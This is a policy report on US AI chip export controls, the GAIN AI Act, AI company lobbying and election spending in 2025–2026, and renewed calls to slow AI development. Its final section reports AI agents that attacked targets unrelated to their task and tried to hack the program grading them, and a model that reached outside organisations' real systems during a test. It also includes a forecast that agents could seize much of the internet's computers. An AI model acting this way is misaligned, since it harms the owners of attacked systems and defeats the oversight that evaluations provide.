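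A seller would have needed a licence to export these chips to companies based in a "country of concern". Fedasiuk (2025), in *The White House Risks Squandering Its Own AI Leadership*, counted China and 24 others, all either under an American arms embargo or on the list of state sponsors of terrorism. To apply, the seller had to certify that:

- it had publicly offered the chips to American buyers for at least 15 business days, and had given preference to any who asked for them and promptly took steps to complete the purchase;
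- it had no backlog of American orders for the same chip, or for a comparable one that drew on much the same production or supply;
- it could not reasonably foresee that the sale would cause such a backlog, or reduce critical production capacity for Americans, in the next 12 months;
- it was not giving foreign buyers better prices or terms.

The bill would have required the Commerce Department to refuse any application without this certificate. The department could still have refused an application that had one, so the bill would have added a condition to the existing controls.

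The September drafts were much broader. In the Congressional Record's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), an early amendment made sellers disclose the price and quantity of each planned sale. The Semiconductor Industry Association's president, Neuffer (2025), wrote to congressional leaders on 5 September that it would be "virtually impossible" for any company to make the certification. By November the sponsors had dealt with many of his complaints:

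| The Association's complaint in September | The November bill |
|---|---|
| Any American could block a sale indefinitely by showing interest | The buyer had to request the chips and take real steps to buy them within 15 business days |
| Normal production time might count as a backlog | Only documented orders that the seller could not fill within standard lead times counted |
| Sellers would have to publish confidential information | Sellers did not have to publish customers' names, prices or contract terms |
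| Licences would extend to more than 140 new countries | The bill's licence requirement applied only to buyers from countries of concern |
| The controls would reach chips for gaming consoles | Only chips designed or marketed for data centres counted |
| Companies could not move chips between their own offices | The certificate did not apply to chips made exclusively for internal use |

### The exemption for cloud providers

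The November bill also created a category of "trusted United States persons", which in practice meant large American cloud providers. Under the existing rules, an American company needed a licence to send advanced chips to many countries, even for its own use. Microsoft had to get licences for its data centres in the United Arab Emirates, where it planned to invest $15.2 billion between 2023 and 2029, according to ARY News' *Microsoft to invest over $15 billion in UAE, secures US export licenses*.

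A trusted company would no longer have needed these licences, as long as the chips stayed under its ownership and control and did not go to a country of concern. To qualify, it would have had to secure its data centres against smuggling, limit ownership from countries of concern to 10%, undergo yearly checks, and keep at least half of its compute in the United States. Fedasiuk, who supported the bill, thought cloud providers were mostly doing these things already and called the exemption a "get-out-of-jail-free" card.

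The exemption was much looser than the AI Diffusion Rule. A provider with a million H100s could have placed up to half a million of them in the Emirates under the GAIN AI Act, but only 70,000 under the Diffusion Rule.

Amazon and Microsoft therefore had a reason, largely unrelated to China, to support the bill. Axios' *White House moves to block bill restricting AI chip exports* (2025) reported that the two companies welcomed the changes to the text. The press first reported Amazon's support on 13 November, a week after the senators introduced the bill with the exemption.

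### Who took which side

Microsoft supported the bill publicly. Officials at Amazon's cloud business privately told Senate staff that they supported it too, and Anthropic also supported it, according to Business Recorder's *Amazon, Microsoft back effort to restrict Nvidia’s exports to China, WSJ reports* (2025). All three competed with Chinese companies that wanted Nvidia's chips. Anthropic had been asking for tighter controls before the bill existed, and it could gain from them without the exemption.

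Google and Meta took no position. Meta had little use for the exemption because it did not run a large cloud business. Google did run one, and it had complained in March that export rules burdened American cloud providers, so its silence is harder to explain by commercial interests.

OpenAI and AMD appear to have made no public statement about the bill. AMD would have needed the same certificates as Nvidia, but it sold far fewer AI chips, and Tom's Hardware expected a ban on sales to China to hurt it much less than Nvidia. AMD could leave the argument to the Semiconductor Industry Association. OpenAI had announced a very large equipment deal with Nvidia in September. In Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports*, Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group that supported the bill, said developers kept quiet because Nvidia "can move you to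 the back of the line". He offered no example of Nvidia doing this, and a developer with little to gain from the bill would have kept quiet anyway.

Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association led the opposition. ITI (2025), a trade association with 80 members across chips, cloud services and models, called the September text "overly broad" and warned that Chinese chip makers would not face the same paperwork. The White House also opposed the bill. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, wanted as much of the world as possible to run on American technology. He argued that "excessive bureaucratic delays are a gift for Huawei", according to CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI*.

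In the CSIS article, the trade lawyer Thomas Howell called the bill protectionism because it gave American customers priority for chips that were weak enough to sell to China. This is a fair description of the right of first refusal, and Banks called the bill "America first". But protectionism and security overlap here. Fedasiuk argued that every American chip sold in China lets Huawei sell one of its own elsewhere. If he is right, sales to China help Huawei expand abroad, which Sacks wanted to avoid.

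### Were American buyers short of chips?

The sponsors' main claim was that Americans were waiting for chips while Nvidia sold to China. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) and the conservative think tank American Compass set out the evidence in a letter to Senate leaders on 9 September. Buyers had reserved about 12 months' output of Blackwell, Nvidia's newest line of chips, in late 2024, and on 27 August 2025 Jensen Huang told investors, "Everything's sold out." Factories had limited capacity for advanced packaging, the step that joins processors to memory, and some analysts expected this bottleneck to last through 2028.

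An Nvidia spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that the company's sales abroad "do not deprive U.S. customers of anything". Nvidia also said Huang's remark was about renting chips in the cloud, not buying them. A start-up may find that every H100 for rent is taken even though Nvidia still has H100s to sell to any cloud provider that can install them. The policy analyst Paul Triolo argued that long waits were normal for such complex products. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had said the country had "more than enough chips" for its plans over the next couple of years.

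The strongest evidence against a chip shortage came from Microsoft and Amazon, which supported the bill. On 29 October Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told investors that in recent years the company had not really been short of processors but of "the space or the power". A day later Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that "maybe the bottleneck is power", though he thought it might later move to chips. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025), which quotes both remarks, opposed the bill and disclosed that Amazon and Microsoft donate to Brookings. If the companies' accounts were accurate, the exemption was probably worth more to them than priority in buying chips.

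Smaller buyers may still have been short of chips, because start-ups and universities cannot order enormous quantities long in advance as Amazon and Microsoft do. Warren made this argument when the Senate passed the bill.

Buyers and sellers also disputed whether selling chips to China left fewer for Americans. Nvidia insisted that selling the H20 had no effect on its other products. This was true of H20s it had already made, since few Americans wanted them. But Brian McGrail of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund pointed out to Transformer that the H20 used the same kinds of components and factories as Nvidia's other chips. Nvidia could therefore have made more Blackwells instead of new H20s. Gregory Allen, who works at CSIS but disagreed with Howell's conclusion, thought that since 2022 every chip sold to China would have reduced the supply for other customers.

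Production was probably tight enough that making new chips for China would have left fewer for other buyers, but the largest American buyers were not waiting for chips. The case for the act was therefore weaker than its sponsors claimed, though Nvidia's flat denial also went too far.

### What the answer meant for Nvidia

Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that Nvidia had contradicted itself and would lose little under the act. If chips were plentiful, Nvidia could fill every American order, certify that it had done so and keep selling to China. If chips were scarce, American customers would buy the chips it could not sell to China.

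This works for the right of first refusal. Suppose Nvidia has found a Chinese buyer for chips worth $1 billion. If no American buyer wants them, the bill adds some paperwork and a few weeks' delay. If Americans buy them all, Nvidia still gets $1 billion and loses only the premium the Chinese buyer would have paid, which at 10% is $100 million. Fedasiuk thought Chinese buyers paid more than the big American cloud companies.

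The backlog test could have cost Nvidia far more. If the company were late with a single $10 million American order for a comparable chip, it could not sign the certificate, and the Commerce Department would have to refuse the licence for the whole $1 billion. Nvidia could rush the late order through, but by then it might be late with another. A mild shortage could therefore stop every sale to China, including sales of H20s that no American had asked for. Nvidia would lose most in a mild shortage, because it would have few American buyers to replace the Chinese ones, whereas in a severe shortage it could resell everything at home. Bloomberg Government expected the bill to "effectively bar" Nvidia and AMD from sales to China (*White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports*, 2025).

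Sellers also had to consider what they had told investors when deciding whether a backlog was foreseeable. If Huang told shareholders that everything was sold out, he would have trouble telling the Commerce Department that he foresaw no backlog. Brookings warned that officials could use hindsight to challenge an honest forecast, and that "standard" lead times were open to dispute. It added that Chinese customers would offer less for chips if an American buyer could take them at the last minute.

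Nvidia was selling almost no data-centre chips to China that autumn, so the bill would have cost it very little at first. It was lobbying to protect future sales, which also depended on the US and Chinese governments allowing them.

### How the bill fell out of the defence act

The Senate passed the defence act on 9 October by 77 votes to 20. GAIN was in a package of amendments that Senate leaders treated as noncontroversial, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025), so the vote is weak evidence of how many senators would have supported the proposal by itself. The House had passed its own defence act without GAIN, and negotiators from the two chambers had to decide whether to keep it.

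Sacks had been urging Senate Republicans to drop the proposal since September, according to Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). The administration feared it would conflict with recent deals on chip sales to China. But Ammon News' *Amazon, Microsoft Back Effort to Curb Nvidia's Exports to China* reported that White House officials told Banks the bill would have a limited effect because the Commerce Department already controlled chip exports. By 19 November the White House's legislative staff were backing Sacks, and officials were calling key lawmakers, including House Majority Leader Steve Scalise. Axios put the bill's chances at "slim to none".

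Nvidia had spent $3.5 million on lobbying of all kinds that year, according to investingLive (2025). On 3 December Huang met Trump in Washington and appeared outside House Speaker Mike Johnson's office, where he told reporters he was there to "answer questions about AI". The same day, Bloomberg reported that negotiators had left GAIN out of the defence bill, in an article that Transport Topics carried as *Nvidia’s Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*. Trump signed the defence bill on 18 December, and GAIN's supporters turned to other proposals.

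Huang said lawmakers were "wise" to drop the bill, which he considered even more harmful to the United States than the Diffusion Rule, TechRadar reported. The comparison had some basis in September, when the drafts extended licensing to most of the world, but it did not fit the November bill, which would have made it easier for American cloud providers to take Nvidia's chips abroad.

Huang's visit probably changed little, because the bill was already in serious trouble two weeks earlier. His influence on the administration over the preceding months mattered more. Axios reported that he had convinced key officials that the United States gains when an American company serves the Chinese market. But when he asked Trump to discuss chip sales with Xi Jinping, other officials blocked the idea. Sacks had his own reasons for wanting exports, so it is hard to separate Nvidia's influence from beliefs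 the White House already held.

### The H200 decision

On 8 December, five days after Huang's visit, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China and that the US government would take 25%. The policy also covered AMD's MI325X, according to *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026). The H200 has larger and faster memory than the H100 but uses the same processor, so its total processing performance is also 15,824. Banks and Warren had wanted Congress to declare, in their September amendment, that the government should refuse licences for chips scoring 4,800 or more on that measure.

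The Commerce Department put the policy into a rule in January 2026. Officials would judge applications case by case instead of presuming they would refuse them. Exporters had to certify, among other things, that their Chinese customers had checks to keep the chips from the military. Shipments of each chip to China could not exceed 50% of its American sales. That could still amount to nearly 900,000 H200s or their equivalent, about twice the expected output of Chinese factories in 2026.

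The Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) later claimed that the rule included GAIN's "core principles". The rule's percentage limit does tie sales to China to American sales, but it protects American buyers less than a right of first refusal, because Nvidia may sell more to China whenever it sells more at home, even if some American buyers are still waiting.

The government collects its 25% as a tariff, perhaps to avoid the Constitution's ban on taxing exports, though Khawam notes that critics question whether this is legal. The charge is also relevant to the dispute about shortages, because if Nvidia pays all of it, a Chinese customer has to pay a third more than an American for Nvidia to keep the same amount. A company that had too few chips and considered only this year's revenue would sell them at home. Nvidia's eagerness to sell H200s to China suggests that it expected to have enough for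 both countries, could charge Chinese buyers much more, or badly wanted to keep Chinese programmers on its software.

### Nvidia's investment in Anthropic

On 13 November, the press named Anthropic as a supporter of the GAIN AI Act. On 18 November, Nvidia, which was still trying to defeat the bill, agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion, and Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, running on Nvidia's chips.

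Transformer reported that some people had suspected Anthropic was willing to annoy Nvidia because it also used Amazon's and Google's chips and so depended on Nvidia less. If that had been the main reason for Anthropic's position, the deal should have softened it by tying the two companies more closely together. But in January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared selling advanced chips to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Anthropic still had a commercial reason to want controls, because it competed with Chinese developers.

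Nvidia had good business reasons to invest in a company that lobbied against it. Anthropic split its computing among chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, and part of the $30 billion it had promised Microsoft would now return to Nvidia as chip sales. The public terms did not require Anthropic to keep quiet about exports, and Amodei's later remarks suggest that no private terms did either.

Microsoft and Amazon also kept buying Nvidia's chips while they supported the bill. The companies' alliances varied by law. Microsoft and Anthropic agreed on GAIN in November but had disagreed that summer about the moratorium on state AI laws.

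## Lobbying spending and election money, 2023 to 2026

Nvidia's investment in Anthropic did not bring their lobbying positions closer. In the second quarter of 2026, with several chip export bills before Congress, Anthropic reported spending $1.97 million on federal lobbying and Nvidia $1.25 million (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*). These are small sums for such companies. At the revenue rate in its November results, Nvidia takes in $1.25 million in less than a minute and a half. Far more money went into the midterm elections.

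### What the companies spent on lobbying

The model developers spent little on federal lobbying in 2023, when OpenAI reported $260,000 and Anthropic $280,000 for the whole year. By 2026 each was spending several times as much in a single quarter, though still much less than the older technology companies. The figures below come from Stan, Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026), and Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report. Nvidia's 2025 figure is from Legis1, a site that tracks Congress.

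| Company | Federal lobbying reported in 2026 | Compared with earlier periods |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.99 million in the second quarter, $5.9 million in the third | Second quarter 15% below the first |
| Google | About $6.5 million in the first half | Much the same as in earlier years |
| Microsoft | About $5 million in the first half | Much the same as in earlier years |
| Anthropic | $3.53 million in the first half, $1.97 million of it in the second quarter | Nearly three times the first half of 2025 |
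| OpenAI | $2.22 million in the first half, $1.2 million of it in the second quarter | Nearly twice the first half of 2025 |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million in the second quarter | $1.9 million in the third quarter of 2025 |

Anthropic passed Nvidia partly because Nvidia was spending less than it had the year before. In early 2024 Nvidia paid two outside firms $80,000 each for a quarter's work, and a year later it spent close to $1 million in a quarter, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Spent Nearly A Million Dollars In Just 3 Months*. If it spent $3.5 million in the first nine months of 2025, it spent about $600,000 in the second quarter. The government stopped Nvidia's H20 sales to China that quarter, so its spending does not match its troubles very closely.

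The big technology companies, including Nvidia and Tesla, spent a combined $21.25 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, almost the same as in the first. OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $3.17 million. Meta alone spent nearly twice that, but it also lobbies on child safety, privacy and competition.

Lobbying spending rose again in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 23% more than in the second quarter and 61% more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. POGO put their total since the start of 2024 at about $37 million, roughly half of it from 2026.

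These figures do not match the table. A rise of 23% to $7.5 million implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but the three companies' totals in the table add up to $4.42 million. The watchdog may have added the reports of outside lobbying firms, even though a company's own total should already include their fees. Both sets of figures show spending rising, but subtracting one from the other would be a mistake.

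### What the filings list

Both OpenAI and Anthropic told Congress that they had lobbied on cybersecurity, copyright, cloud computing and defence procurement, the last of which concerns selling to the government, not regulation. Anthropic's report for the first quarter of 2026 also listed the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill to let Congress block chip exports, according to *英伟达听证会背后，Anthropic派系的五年围猎* (Sleepy, 2026), a Chinese commentary hostile to the company. The filing did not give Anthropic's position on the bill, and the company had declined to comment when a House committee approved it that January.

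In early 2024, Nvidia's outside lobbyists listed their topics as the CHIPS Act (which subsidises American chip factories), chip design, AI policy, international trade and wireless technology. One of Nvidia's lobbying firms, The Nickles Group, reported $320,000 over four filings, according to Congress.wiki. Later topics include chip security and competition law. These entries do not show that Nvidia wanted to sell more chips to China.

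### The Semiconductor Industry Association's campaign

In December 2026 CBS News reported in *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* that the company's general counsel, Tim Teter, helped lead a lobbying effort of nearly $10.5 million at the Semiconductor Industry Association, where he had long been a board member. The effort aimed to preserve the industry's ability to sell technology to China. The sum, which was outside Nvidia's own lobbying reports, is more than eight times what the company reported for the second quarter of 2026, though the campaign may have lasted much longer than a quarter.

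Teter also oversees Nvidia's own government affairs team, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang's 'pitbull' lawyer ran $10 million lobbying campaign* (2026). CBS's sources said he spoke several times a day with government officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Phone calls cost almost nothing, so even a complete account of Nvidia's spending would show little of this access.

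The Association's single total does not show which members wanted the campaign or paid for it. If a member contributes $1 million of the $10 million budget and persuades the board to adopt its priorities, companies that may care much less about the issue pay the other $9 million. The request then reaches lawmakers in the name of the whole industry.

Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat from Illinois, co-sponsored the Chip Security Act, a bill to verify where exported AI chips are. In March 2026 the Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster said representatives of Nvidia, an Association member, had privately told him in technical discussions that "of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relayed an interview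 in MIT Technology Review.

Foster wanted the bill to pass, and Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond when reporters asked it to confirm his account. Both statements could also be honest, since Nvidia might be able to track its chips when a smaller member of the Association cannot, and a company can oppose a rule it thinks feasible. But Nvidia's general counsel sat on the Association's board and helped direct its lobbying, so the company was well placed to correct the Association's claim if it thought it wrong.

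Investigators have since looked into the lobbying. Bowell reports in *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push* that Teter testified behind closed doors on Capitol Hill on 2 December. Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings* reports that senior Democrats on two congressional committees had opened an inquiry into the Trump administration's dealings with Nvidia after Jensen Huang resigned.

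### Who paid for the super PACs

AI companies, their executives and their investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and non-profit groups before the 2026 midterms, according to *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) by Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for tighter rules on election money. Most of the money went to two networks with opposing goals.

Leading the Future started in August 2025 with around $100 million. It wants light regulation and one national set of AI rules that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz of Andreessen Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its largest donors, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). An earlier article, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), said the money was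 meant to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them.

The Public First network wants stronger AI safeguards, and Anthropic is its best-known backer. Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's non-profit, Public First Action, in February 2026 and another $20 million in late July. That $40 million is about eleven times what the company spent on federal lobbying in the first half of the year. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money to the network's PAC, according to Sleepy. In July, Public First Action also announced a $15 million project to win conservatives over to AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*).

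Each network has one arm for Republicans and another for Democrats, so it can have allies whichever party controls Congress. Meta acted separately and concentrated on the states. It set up a super PAC for California in August 2025 and another, the American Technology Excellence Project, for races in other states in September. This made sense for a company worried about state AI laws, since a seat in a state legislature usually costs far less to contest than one in Congress.

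Anthropic has donated in support of AI regulation, so Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a campaign group called the Alliance for Secure AI Action, was wrong to tell the Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Critics of Anthropic, including the former diplomat James Andrew Lewis, say companies like it benefit from regulation because "it hinders your competitors" (Earle 2026, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*). Donors on both sides had money at stake, and OpenAI's investors would save on compliance if Leading the Future succeeded.

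Leading the Future also made its spending hard to follow by routing more than $30 million through newly created companies in Delaware, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis of campaign filings in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). Bot Mutiny also reports a watchdog's allegation that this breaks federal disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to Sledge's questions.

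### The fight over Alex Bores

The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan, where the party's supporters chose their candidate for Congress. The district is so Democratic that the primary effectively decides who wins the seat. Far fewer people vote in it than in the November general election, so advertising money goes further.

Alex Bores, a New York state assembly member, had co-written the state's RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him, by Stan's account. Sledge put the total for both sides at $21.3 million, and Earle counted only about $10 million from groups linked to Anthropic. The counts presumably differ because they include different groups. On any of them, the safety side spent more than its opponents, but Bores came second to another assembly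 member, Micah Lasher.

Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so if Leading the Future wanted the seat to go to someone who would oppose state AI laws, it probably failed, though it did keep one author of such a law out of Congress. Bores told Sledge that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

### The results in November

Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November, and anger about AI data centres helped them in some key races, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026). Voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the election cycle. The table shows the main races, with most figures from *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

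| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District (primary) | Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against Alex Bores. Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Groups linked to Leading the Future: $4.1 million to $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in her primary. Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger rules: $612,000 against her | Buckhout lost |
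| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) in his primary | Marques lost in November |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) in his primary | Ricketts won |
| Michigan, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group: just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (Republican) | Rogers lost |
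| Maine, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for Susan Collins (Republican) | Collins lost |

Both networks mostly lost when they backed Republicans in close races, but it was a good year for Democrats, and many of those candidates would have lost anyway. Annie Andrews, who won in South Carolina, had called her opponent "Data Center Darline". The Democrat Public First backed in Colorado won, but a super PAC funded by a cryptocurrency billionaire had also spent $977,000 to help him in his primary.

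White counted twelve competitive races with a result by the next morning and found that the side backed by AI and cryptocurrency money had lost nine. The two industries had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. But more than $64 million of the money on the losing side was cryptocurrency money spent on one Ohio Senate race. The AI money behind losing candidates in her list was about $7 million, less than a tenth of what the AI super PACs spent.

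The two main networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, and by late October only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes this as a way to buy or reward the loyalty of near-certain winners and improve a PAC's win record. A high win rate therefore doesn't show that the money decided any races. White concludes that most of the money spent where it could have made a difference went to losing candidates.

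Taking AI money also became a risk for candidates. Democratic campaigns and their allies ran only two advertisements mentioning Big Tech between 2020 and 2024, but in 2026 they used the subject in 136 federal and governors' races, according to Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026). One advertisement attacked Buckhout because an AI super PAC supported her. Tech Oversight is a campaign group that wants Democrats to keep campaigning on the subject, and many of the advertisements were about electricity prices or billionaires rather than AI law. Even so, Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future ended the cycle with just over $20 million in the bank.

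### Did chip makers give?

Chip makers do not appear among the main donors to either network. Campaign Legal Center names OpenAI, Anthropic, Altman, Brockman, Andreessen and Horowitz as donors of the $180 million. Nvidia or AMD could still have given to a non-profit that does not publish its donors.

Chip makers had good reasons not to give heavily to either network. The networks were fighting over rules for models, which hardly affect chip makers. Nvidia had also invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, which use its chips, so a large donation to either network would have helped one customer campaign against another. Nvidia most needed export licences, which depend on the Commerce Department and the president, whom Teter and Huang could reach directly.

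### Does the money change law?

Campaign Legal Center argues that companies tend to get the policies they pay for, citing the AI industry's donations to President Trump's inauguration and its later influence over policy. But before he took office, Trump had promised to undo Biden's AI policies, and it is hard to tell a company that buys a policy from one that pays to stay on good terms with a politician who already agrees with it.

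Sleepy makes the same kind of argument about Anthropic. Amodei met Senator Elizabeth Warren on 10 February 2026, and she then announced that she would sponsor a chip export bill. Within days of the meeting, Anthropic made its first $20 million gift to Public First. But Warren had already co-written the GAIN AI Act in 2025, and Ricketts, whom Public First supported in Nebraska, had proposed a bill against chip sales to China two months before the gift.

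For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how companies influence policy. Fifteen named agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions officials consider at all, and 13 named direct advocacy. Fewer mentioned influence over academics and the media. The sample is small, and the experts described what they believed was happening without measuring its effect. If they are right, though, lobbying totals leave out much of companies' influence, because a company can shape an agenda with a research paper or a private briefing.

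*Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), the best-known broad study of American lobbying, suggests that money matters less than people expect. Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues picked 98 issues on which people were lobbying in Washington, interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials, and followed the issues for four years. The side with more resources won only slightly more often than the other. Most proposals failed, so whoever defended the existing law usually won. However, each side often included both rich and poor groups, which blurs the comparison. The researchers also started from issues people were already lobbying on, and money may have most of its effect earlier, by keeping an issue from coming up at all.

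The AI fights fit this pattern fairly well. Nvidia, which spent less on lobbying than Meta, Google or Microsoft, was defending the existing rules when Congress dropped the GAIN AI Act. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) described the result as a massive lobbying win. The much richer coalition behind the state-law moratorium wanted to change the law and lost. Opponents of California's SB 1047 were also defending the status quo and won. The exceptions are SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which passed only after legislators had removed many of the duties that developers disliked. Lobbying may therefore affect a bill's contents more than whether it passes, which a count of wins and losses would not show.

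The evidence that money buys access is stronger. In an experiment published in 2016, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman worked with a campaign group that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. They told some offices, chosen at random, that the people attending were donors, and told the others only that they were local constituents. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to attend when they expected donors. Because the offices were chosen at random, the difference cannot be due to donors choosing friendlier politicians. But the experiment did not measure votes, and the donors were ordinary people rather than companies that can spend millions.

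In 2018, Kalla and Broockman also reviewed experiments on campaign contact and advertising. Their best estimate was that neither affects how people vote in general elections, except in rare circumstances. They found effects in primaries, where voters cannot simply go by party. This would make the networks' heavy spending on primaries sensible, even though the most expensive primary went badly for the side that spent more.

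The $8 million campaign against Bores may also have deterred other legislators from writing AI laws. This is hard to measure because nobody records the bills that legislators decide not to introduce. The campaign did not stop California from passing more AI laws in September 2026, after Bores lost, or three senators from negotiating a bill to let the government block unsafe models. Most of the members elected in November will take their seats in January 2027. Researchers can then compare the votes on AI bills of members whom either network supported with those of similar members whom neither supported.

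## October 2025 to December 2026: new calls to stop or slow down, some from developers

While the election money of 2026 went into a fight over rules for AI, people inside and outside the companies were again asking whether anyone should build more powerful models at all. Campaigners demanded a ban in October 2025. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, neither of whom had signed the pause letter, agreed that the industry should slow down. Nvidia's chief executive told the industry to go as fast as it could.

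### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, published a one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence. The signatories called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported building it.

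Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) defined superintelligence as AI vastly more capable than humans. Besides Hinton and the prince, the call's signatories included Steve Bannon, formerly President Trump's chief strategist. The AI Safety Newsletter, whose publisher had organised the 22-word statement of 2023, reported more than 50,000 signatories, including religious leaders and five Nobel laureates. A one-sentence statement is harder to sign while disagreeing with much of it, as some people had done with the pause letter.

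One signatory wrote in Asia Times that the Statement was not a call for a temporary pause like the one in 2023. The pause letter named a model and a minimum period, so developers would have had to stop at once and could have hoped to resume after six months. The Statement has no end date, so the ban would be permanent if scientists never agreed or the public was never persuaded. The people who wanted to build superintelligence would have to make the case for lifting it.

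In the short run, though, the Statement would have stopped much less. A developer could have kept training larger models until somebody decided that the next one might be superintelligent. The Statement did not specify who would decide this or by what method, nor how a government would measure consensus and public support. Chip makers would have lost few sales at first under such a ban.

### June 2026: a voluntary framework and a forced withdrawal

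No government adopted the ban. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which the government would get access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and Anthropic could not restore them until 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October the legal site Lawfare described the result as a de facto licensing system.

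Sam Altman and Microsoft's Brad Smith had asked for licences in 2023, but wanted Congress to create them. Under a statute, a developer would normally know what standard it had to meet and how to appeal. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about its framework, so outsiders could not tell what a model had to do to pass.

The episode was awkward for Anthropic, which had spent years asking the same department for stricter export controls, including controls on some model weights. It also weakens the claim that developers support regulation because they expect to control it, since Anthropic lost 19 days of sales of its best models when officials used a power it had wanted them to use more.

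### September 2026: the essay and the pledges

In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", as Lau and colleagues reported. The next day Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had reached other organisations' real systems during a cybersecurity test, the fourth such incident.

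On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive asked the whole industry to slow down in an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons. The first was that AI progress had become drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which a large group of AI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them.

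Amodei acknowledged that the attack had hurt nobody and caused little economic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He did not show how he had arrived at this forecast. But several companies had disclosed break-ins by their own models, which they would not have invented to attract customers.

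He proposed three steps:

- Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law made this difficult.
- Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

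Anthropic committed only to the first step, and Amodei asked governments to make other developers match it. He also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thought the 2023 proposal had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believed that with the models of 2026, an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

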